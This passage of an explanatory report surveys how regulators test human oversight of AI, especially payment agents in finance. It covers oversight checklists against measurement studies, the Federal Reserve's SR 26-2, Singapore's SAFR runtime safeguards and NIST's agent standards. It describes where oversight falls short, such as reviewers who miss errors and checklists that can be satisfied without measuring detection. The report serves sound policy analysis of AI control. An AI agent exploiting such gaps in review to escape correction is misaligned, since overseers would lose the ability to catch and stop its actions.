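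*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as "There is a stop button" and "The overseer has received training". This is cheap, but a company could tick every box while its reviewers missed most errors. An auditor could instead run a study that measures whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring a system for a set period. Such studies take expertise and money, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them. The paper suggests adding a study when the checklist result is unclear. Testing reviewers with planted errors during their ordinary work could cost less than a separate study.

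In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. For those models, it recommends comparing outputs with actual outcomes, which it says also helps to evaluate expert judgement. For agents, the same method would mean checking whether approved payments went to the right payees. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the US agencies planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

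Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with banks and technology companies in July 2026. It covers agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, and describes how to authorise their actions, trigger human review and record decisions before any action runs, according to Fintech News Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the safeguards have to operate in real time because agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene. SAFR therefore relies on software to enforce the limits and on people to review selected actions. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

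Singapore's more general guidance on agents recommends gradual rollout, live monitoring and user training that covers common agent failures, according to a summary by Rajah & Tann Asia. Training may help reviewers, but a training certificate doesn't show how many errors they catch.

*Agent Reliability Profiles* lists three priorities for NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative: security evaluations, agent identity and the ability of different systems to work together. Identity standards could help establish which agent requested the Meridian payment and on whose authority, but not whether the clerk noticed the second supplier. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to measure risks but sets no metric or threshold, so a company could follow it without ever testing its reviewers.
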